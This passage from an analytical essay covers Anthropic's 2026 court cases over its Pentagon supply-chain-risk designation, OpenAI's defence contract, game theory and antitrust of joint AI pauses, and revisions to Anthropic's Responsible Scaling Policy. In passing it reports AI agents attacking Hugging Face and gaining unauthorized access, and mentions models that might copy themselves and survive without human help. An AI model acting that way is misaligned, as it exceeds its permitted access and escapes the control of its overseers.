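Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws at once. Congress wrote the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after senators worried in 2010 that a global supply chain exposed military networks to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two laws define a supply chain risk in similar terms, but they differ in a few words that decided the cases.

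| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The military's national security systems | Procurement across the federal government |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where a company sues | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
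| Result for Anthropic | Won, 27 August | Lost 2–1, 25 September |

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that the 2018 law sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. The cover of Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists lawyers from WilmerHale, one of the four firms that had sued over Trump's executive orders. Amodei had earlier stopped using two of the firms that made deals with Trump. Anthropic had an easier time finding lawyers willing to fight the government because some firms had refused to settle.

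The first rulings went in opposite directions. On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the § 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the judges weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the military's AI supply while the United States was at war with Iran.

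### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin's final ruling in August went against the government on almost every claim. She held that Anthropic didn't meet § 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. The law is about adversaries, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements." Anthropic, by contrast, had openly insisted on contract terms.

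The statute also requires the secretary to find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth stated that conclusion in his letter, but nothing in the record showed which alternatives he had considered. The department conceded procedural errors but argued that they were harmless.

Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. The government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that it had no way to access an installed model. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin concluded that the only remaining factor specific to Anthropic was the department's distrust of the company, and that this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism.

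The First Amendment bars the government from punishing protected speech. To win on this claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still have won by proving it would have done the same without the speech. Lin found the government hadn't proved this. The limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The punishment came the day after Amodei's statement.

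The timing seems to me weaker evidence of retaliation than Lin made it. Hegseth had threatened the designation on 24 February, before Amodei's statement, and had tied it to the contract clause. The designation came on the day he had named and for the reason he had given, so the clause alone might explain it. The department's words are stronger evidence. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric," and Michael wrote that the risk had grown as the company behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press."

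Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before punishing it. She rejected the company's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she said the department was free to choose its AI supplier.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

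The majority's main argument was about the word "manipulate." Anthropic said Congress meant something sinister by it, because the word comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority replied that people can manipulate a product without bad intent, and that the statute covers what a supplier does, not why. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. The conservative site RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas accepting that the company did this "with noble intentions."

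The majority then asked whether the department could reasonably see this as a danger. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority cited Claude's past refusals of government requests and the disagreement over the overseas operation. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training," so the department could fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage."

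This seems to conflict with Lin's finding that Anthropic couldn't enforce the limits technologically, but the two judges may have been considering different points in time. Anthropic can't change a model that the military has already installed, but it could train the next one to refuse. The department tests each new model before approving it, though no test can cover every request a soldier might make. This problem is real, but it applies to every AI supplier, and signing the "all lawful uses" clause wouldn't have solved it. The government acknowledged this when it told Lin that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said.

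On free speech, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its views on AI policy. On due process, it held that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough.

Katsas said the two rulings could coexist because § 3252 requires an adversary and § 4713 doesn't. The definitions do differ in this way, but that doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, in the same dispute, yet Lin concluded that he was punishing speech and the D.C. Circuit concluded that he was responding to Anthropic's refusal.

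Henderson objected to the power this gives the government. After the ruling, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat." She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and hadn't meant it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach," according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson.

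I find Henderson's reading more convincing. According to Anthropic, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control." A company that sells the army a truck with a speed limiter controls how the truck operates, so it would meet that part of the definition. The secretary would still have to find a significant risk and rule out gentler measures, but judges rarely second-guess such findings when national security is at stake. The majority's best textual argument is that the same list includes extracting data, which people often do without malice.

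Fifteen groups of outside parties filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and one filed for the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Another was Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who had said that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to choose a fighter jet's missions. Someone can consistently think both that the Pentagon should decide how it uses AI and that it broke the law when it punished a supplier for disagreeing.

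### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the law's procedures, that the ruling conflicted with earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority had ignored evidence of retaliation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

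Thayer's institute urged the court to refuse. The institute cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). The government may also quote a company's public warnings about its technology in court. On 18 November the administration filed its own response, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

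By 20 November, the full court hadn't announced whether it would take the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and courts grant few requests for full-court review.

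Congress could also settle the question. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of a July hearing, noted that the next defence bill contained language against designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. Such a law would protect the next company that refuses, whether or not it helped Anthropic.

For now, Anthropic's two cases have resulted in a partial ban on Claude. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for the Pentagon. Those contractors can still use Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies can use it too.

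### What the two limits didn't cover

Anthropic refused much less than many people assumed. Its terms let the military use Claude to develop weapons and break into foreign computer networks. Its limit on surveillance protected only Americans. Its limit on weapons applied only when no human was involved, so Claude could help choose a target if a person took part in the decision to attack.

In June 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei about the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International described as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, including 120 children. Amodei said that Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that if it had, that use wouldn't have violated the company's limits.

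Amodei's answer was consistent with the policy, and it supports his claim that Anthropic wasn't trying to run military operations. It also means the limits did nothing to prevent some of the worst things that can happen when armies use AI. For example, a tired analyst who accepts a model's list of targets in thirty seconds still counts as a human in the process. Someone who thinks Amodei held the line can reasonably add that his limits left most military uses alone.

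### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon contract itself mattered little to Anthropic's finances, since the full $200 million was worth less than two days' revenue in 2026.

The threat to its business with other customers was much more serious. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of restrictions could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

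It isn't clear how much of the feared loss occurred, because Lin's injunction blocked the broadest measures within a month. Even a loss of $3 billion would have been no more than about 7% of annual revenue at the average pace of the first nine months of 2026. But Anthropic probably can't recover whatever it lost, since the government can't be made to pay damages even if the company eventually wins.

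The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed them from Maven Smart System, a Palantir system the military uses to analyse intelligence and find targets. The dispute also led 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., to abandon an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic could manage without the money. Its revenue kept growing, and it went ahead with plans for a stock market listing while the Pentagon's ban was in force.

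Anthropic's sales growth shows that it could afford to refuse, but not that the refusal brought in enough business to cover its losses. Businesses buy Claude mainly because it is useful to them, and sales might have grown even faster without the dispute. A smaller company that depended on defence contractors might not have survived until the injunction.

The product's quality also seems to have protected Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei was soon discussing it with senior White House officials. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos. The government was therefore working with Anthropic on sensitive systems while telling two courts that it couldn't trust the company.

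### Was the June export order connected?

In June 2026, an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two new models for 18 days. The order may look like another punishment because it came from the same administration and hurt the same company, less than a month after the hearing in the D.C. Circuit.

The evidence for a connection is only circumstantial. A different department issued the order, and its stated target was foreign access, not the American military's use of Claude. The government also lifted the order quickly, without getting Anthropic to give up either limit. A separate security concern is therefore a more likely explanation than an attempt to gain leverage in the Pentagon dispute, though the order may have reminded Anthropic's executives how many ways the government could hurt them.

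### Did Anthropic hold the line?

Anthropic meets the first condition for holding the line more clearly than any of the earlier companies. Its terms for the military included both limits before the department objected to them, and the department signed the July 2025 contract with them in place. Hegseth then demanded in person that Anthropic remove them, and his threats put billions of dollars at risk. Anthropic was still refusing nearly nine months later.

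This record is less clear-cut because Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions when the department first asked. That was sensible if the company had written them for ordinary customers and saw no need to impose them on soldiers. If it had thought they were necessary, it gave up limits it believed in and defended the two that were easiest to explain to the public. The March drafts also leave some doubt about whether an agreement at that point would have kept, weakened or removed the limits.

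Amodei kept his job, perhaps partly because Anthropic's share structure makes him hard to remove. Anthropic never agreed to drop his limits, but they no longer restrict what the Pentagon does with AI, because it has stopped using Claude. Whether the limits prevented any harm is still unclear.

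## Does one company's refusal matter if its rivals do not join it?

On 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. Investors and sales staff will probably cite this case to an executive who is thinking of refusing a customer. They'll argue that refusing costs money and prevents nothing if a rival will do the work anyway. They are often right, but their argument depends on assumptions that didn't all hold in the Pentagon dispute.

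### The arithmetic of substitution

Suppose a customer wants to use AI for some purpose and needs only one supplier. One company refuses. Four rivals could do the same work, and each of them refuses with probability q, whatever the others do. The first company's refusal blocks the use only if all four rivals refuse too:

P(use blocked) = q⁴

If each of four rivals is independently 50% likely to refuse, the chance that all four refuse is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each is 90% likely to refuse, the chance is 66%. For an even chance, each would have to be about 84% likely to refuse.

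The number of rivals matters as much as their principles. With one capable rival instead of four, a q of 0.5 gives a 50% chance. In early 2026 the Pentagon had fewer options than there were AI companies, because Claude was the only model available in its classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available only in unclassified systems, where the companies had already lifted their usual safeguards.

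But a single willing rival reduces the chance to zero, and a source told Axios that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" terms at any level of classification before Anthropic's deadline. By this arithmetic, Amodei's refusal could not have kept AI out of either use. But this leaves out differences in quality between suppliers. Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon standoff unites industry, exposes AI’s new fault lines* reported that current and former officials considered xAI's Grok inferior and hard to deploy quickly, and a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive.

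### Why rivals' decisions are linked

The formula also assumes that rivals decide independently, but they hire from the same pool of researchers and follow one another's disputes closely. Suppose that half the time the industry mood favours refusing, and each rival refuses with probability 0.9. The other half of the time, each refuses with probability 0.1. Each rival still refuses half the time overall, but the chance that all four refuse is 33% instead of 6%, because they tend to refuse together.

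One company's refusal might also create that mood. If it raised each rival's probability of refusing from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of blocking the use would rise to 41%. Amodei (2026) believes that such effects are strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he asked recruits who had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral judge of his own company's influence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on his thezvi newsletter, Mowshowitz worries that candidates have a reason to cite whatever Anthropic is known for, which could mislead rivals about what recruits want.

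A refusal can also make rivals less likely to refuse, because it leaves business for them to take and any punishment serves as a warning. If q fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the chance of blocking the use would be under 1%. At least one Pentagon official acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three labs.

Even a refusal that doesn't prevent a use of AI can delay it. The military, for example, took months to phase Claude out. Delay is most useful when the objection is temporary. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to make lethal decisions. If he was right, a few months without a capable model could prevent some deaths, because the model the military eventually uses may be more reliable. Delay is less useful against surveillance,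 since better models would make surveillance easier.

### What OpenAI signed

A refusal can also affect the terms on which a rival takes the work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the main clauses of its contract and the language the two sides added on 2 March.

| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, read together with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
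| Weapons | No lethal attacks without human involvement | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Unchanged |
| Other decisions | Not among the two limits | No high-stakes decisions for which existing rules require human approval | Unchanged |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, cloud-only access, OpenAI's own filters and cleared staff | Unchanged |

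OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" clause that Anthropic had refused. Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls that language highly unusual, so accepting it was a real concession. The clause is also why OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker on paper. Anthropic's terms barred fully autonomous killing whatever the Pentagon's policy was, while OpenAI's contract bars it only where a law or policy already requires human control. OpenAI says later rule changes wouldn't loosen the contract, because it refers to the rules as they stand today. The published text gives a date for the directive on testing autonomous weapons, but the clause about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so a future Pentagon lawyer might argue that later policy applies.

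OpenAI relies more on engineering than on wording. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself, and its contract allows access only through the cloud. The argument seems right for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less convincing for a weapon that stays connected.

OpenAI's contract looks easier to enforce than Anthropic's. Anthropic couldn't read the military's prompts or alter an installed model, whereas OpenAI runs classifiers, programs that check how customers are using the model, and can update them. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the comparison, concluded that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Still, a weaker rule may protect people better than a strict one if the supplier can check compliance only with the weaker rule.

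The Pentagon's contract with OpenAI is hard to reconcile with its complaint about Anthropic. Officials had objected that a supplier might interfere with a commander's lawful use of AI. They then signed a contract that, by OpenAI's account, gives the company full discretion over its safety system.

The language added to OpenAI's contract on 2 March is the best evidence that Anthropic's refusal had an effect. On 26 February, Anthropic had publicly objected that the government could buy Americans' personal data without a warrant. The new language prohibited deliberate tracking of Americans with "commercially acquired" personal information. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, and Amodei had also warned the Pentagon that a model might collect more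 than its user intended.

OpenAI might have won these terms without Anthropic's help, since Altman had told his staff that he wanted the same two limits. But the Pentagon had just lost the only model in its classified systems and needed a replacement, which must have improved OpenAI's bargaining position. OpenAI also asked the government to offer the same terms to every lab and advised it not to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government ignored that advice, and the limits OpenAI obtained don't bind anyone else.

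### The other suppliers and the employees' letter

By 1 May, eight companies had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems, including OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The Pentagon no longer depended on any one lab, so a second refusal in May would have had much less effect than Anthropic's did in February. Signing an agreement doesn't show which limits a company asked for or obtained.

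In February, some Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," urging their companies' leaders to follow Anthropic. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in," and that this could work only if none of them knew where the others stood. The number of signatories later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

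They were right that a chief executive who expects a rival to accept the Pentagon's terms has little reason to hold out, even if the rival is thinking the same thing. But knowing where the others stand helps only if they want to refuse. xAI had already accepted the terms, and Elon Musk, who runs it, had criticised Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" for their approaches to safety. The chief executives of Google and OpenAI didn't sign the letter, and both companies went on to supply the classified systems.

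### Google, from Project Maven to the weapons pledge

Google's history with the Pentagon shows that a company's refusal may largely disappear over time. Project Maven, which began in 2017, used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against it, some resigned, and the company announced that it wouldn't renew its contract. That June, Google published principles promising not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

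Leaving Maven doesn't count as holding the line under the definition used here, because Google stated its limit only after the dispute began and gave way to its own staff rather than to a customer. It was closer to CVS's decision to stop selling tobacco. Google stayed out of the project for years, but the Pentagon continued it with other contractors, including Palantir.

Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, after nearly seven years. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. No official had publicly demanded the change. Google's rivals had been selling to the military in the meantime, so keeping the pledge meant leaving the business to them. Rivals' willingness to do the work therefore makes a company's refusal less useful from the start, and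 later gives the company a reason to stop refusing.

### Slowing down alone

No single lab can set the pace of the whole industry, as industry leaders have admitted. If the leading lab is three months ahead and pauses for six while its rivals keep their pace, the frontier stands still for only about three months, and then a rival that may be less careful takes the lead. A pause by any other lab doesn't delay the frontier at all.

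Staff at the labs raised this problem in July 2026. In a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier," they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that they were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

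Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that labs must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He thought that even an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

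Under his three-step plan, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators straight away, without waiting for anyone. The companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

Altman matched the promise on evaluators the same day, which is good evidence that one company's commitment can lead a rival to do the same when doing so requires little sacrifice. Unlike Altman, Musk and Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and he pointed to a model that Meta had delayed on its own.

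Musk later qualified his support, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would protect people from its misuse, but it wouldn't address Amodei's first concern, since a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

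Anthropic's stock market prospectus was more cautious than its chief executive's essay. In thezvi's interpretation, Anthropic will take on embedded evaluators by itself but thinks the rest of the plan is worthwhile only if the whole industry joins. Amodei said in his November essay that Anthropic had begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily, but he still called for laws to bind everyone. Pachocki put more faith in companies acting first. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him hoping that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the labs had common safety standards.

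### Two games with the same result

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops, but if both continue, they end up worse off than if both had stopped.

Anthropic has described its own preferences differently. It said in an essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. A company with those preferences is playing an assurance game, in which each side wants to stop as long as it is sure that the other will. The two games differ only in how a company ranks its two best outcomes, as these invented scores show:

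| Outcome for the company | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 4 |
| It continues while the rival pauses | 4 | 3 |
| Both continue | 2 | 2 |
| It pauses while the rival continues | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, continuing scores higher whatever the rival does. Proof that the rival has stopped doesn't help, because the company would rather take advantage of the pause than join it. Only a penalty for continuing, such as a fine, will change its choice. In the assurance game, the best response to a pause is to pause, so reliable proof could be enough. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, the company should pause when

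4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which means that p must be more than two-thirds. With four independent rivals, any one of which could spoil the pause by continuing, each would have to be just over 90% likely to stop. Five companies that all sincerely want to slow down could therefore all keep going because none of them is confident enough in the other four.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a lab would pause if its rivals did or would exploit their pause to get ahead. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, asked every lab to pause the training of its most powerful models for six months. The request collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused, which is consistent with either possibility. Public statements don't settle the question, because a company that planned to exploit a rival's pause would also say that it would stop if the others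 did.

If outsiders could check whether labs had stopped, a company that still refused to pause would show that it preferred to race. One such company might be enough to keep the others from pausing, which is the best argument for legislation. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei saying that regulation is the most effective method because it covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily."

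Governments are in a similar position. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." Chinese state media called the proposal an attempt to hold China back, and Amodei had given them some grounds by also arguing for tighter controls on advanced chip sales to China. An agreement among American labs would leave out Chinese developers, though Alberto thinks they are too far behind for a slowdown to end the United States' lead.

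### What antitrust law allows

Any company may slow its own work, but rivals that agree to slow down together risk breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason," weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat some kinds as illegal per se, whatever their justification. They usually treat agreements among competitors to limit output this way, and a joint pause could look very much like one.

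Felstead applies this to three versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses, and others pause similar work:

1. If each lab decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
2. If the labs sign a formal agreement to pause, a court might condemn it per se.
3. If each lab instead signs a separate contract with a common auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another company's output.

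Features such as binding commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would give each lab confidence in the others, but they would also prove that the labs had made an illegal agreement. Sincere concern for safety may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

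Antitrust law leaves the labs more room to cooperate than this suggests, provided that they don't discuss how fast to develop models or when to release them. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Justice Department antitrust head Stanley Woodward said that any frontier lab with a concern could have a meeting. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

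Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the two together would protect established companies from challengers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules.

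Their suspicion is reasonable, since members of a cartel would describe it in much the same way as companies making a sincere safety agreement. A waiver could reduce the risk by covering only pauses that an independent body triggers in response to a stated danger. A law requiring every developer to stop at a defined level of capability would avoid most of the problem, because developers would be obeying a statute rather than agreeing among themselves to stop. Felstead sees no sign that Congress is about to pass such a law.

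Within a week of Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers filed the first lawsuit, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's renamed company) on behalf of subscribers nationwide. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the leaders' public replies on 12 September were part of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. An agreement may be difficult to prove because the leaders endorsed a direction without setting a date, a limit or a penalty.

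Antitrust law could also have complicated the joint refusal that employees wanted in February. In a 1990 case that Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* cites, the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the government paid them more. AI companies that jointly turned down the Pentagon would have been asking for limits on use instead of money, which might have led a court to rule differently. Each company could have avoided most of the risk by deciding alone and announcing its own limits. Its rivals would still have known its position, although the subscribers' lawsuit shows that companies can be sued over public statements too.

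## Do AI companies keep their safety commitments when keeping them is costly?

A company can slow down on its own without an antitrust waiver, and the leading labs have all published safety frameworks describing how they would handle a dangerous model. What they did in 2026 didn't closely match those frameworks. In February, Anthropic withdrew its strongest promise to pause, before any lab had paused alone to its own disadvantage. In November it delayed its next model, although its policy probably didn't require it to. OpenAI stopped work several times, mostly after its own agents had gained unauthorized access.

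### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's standards for handling dangerous biological materials. Level 2 covered the models that existed then. Level 3 was for a model that substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, for example with biological weapons, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each higher level required tighter security before training and stricter safeguards before release. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to make them safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect."

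The promise worked like a tripwire. Anthropic would test a model every time its effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the level it considered dangerous. If D is the dangerous level, a model that just escapes notice at D/6 can grow to

4 × D/6 = 2D/3

before the next test, so the company should get its warning while a third of the distance remains.

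If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training. If staff concluded that the test had been too cautious, they could resume only after the company rewrote the policy and the board approved the change. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock away its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and executives would decide whether to delete them.

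Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. When it measured the risk from its own models, it would not count other companies' language models as part of the background risk, because the fact that those models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." It might loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

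### How the promise loosened

The changelog in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records several changes to the company's commitments. In October 2024 the company gave up the fixed sixfold margin, saying that testing was too immature to justify a precise number, and stopped requiring the board to approve tests in advance. In March 2025 it stopped promising to define each level's tests by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that Level 3 security needn't stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and it put Level 3 safeguards into use that month.

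Each change had a technical defence. On insiders, Anthropic argued that the misuse it feared required large numbers of people to get unguarded access, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the safeguards than from a theft. After all these revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with its central promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

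Version 3.0 ended that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following unilaterally. A firm promise to delay remained in two situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
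| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A careless rival is close behind or ahead | No promise to delay |

The situation in the bottom row follows from what the policy leaves out. In that situation, the pressure to keep going would be greatest, and the 2023 promise would still have applied.

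Both firm promises depend on the term "highly capable." In February this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In July Anthropic specified that the threshold wouldn't count as crossed if AI tools merely kept progress from slowing. Suppose a chip shortage halved the pace of research and AI tools doubled it again. The overall pace would be unchanged, so neither promise would apply, even though the tools accounted for half the progress. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to mark the start of a dramatic acceleration, which it admitted was hard to define.

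Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The board and the trust must approve in advance only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that rivals' models add most of the risk anyway. The policy now leaves more to judgement than fixed thresholds did, so it matters more who holds those two posts.

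The new policy took effect on the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over the Pentagon contract, but there is little evidence that Anthropic gave up one commitment so that it could keep the other. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates one of the goals that accompanied the new policy to 19 February, five days before the ultimatum. The Pentagon was objecting to limits on how customers use Claude, which are in a different document from the policy.

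### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

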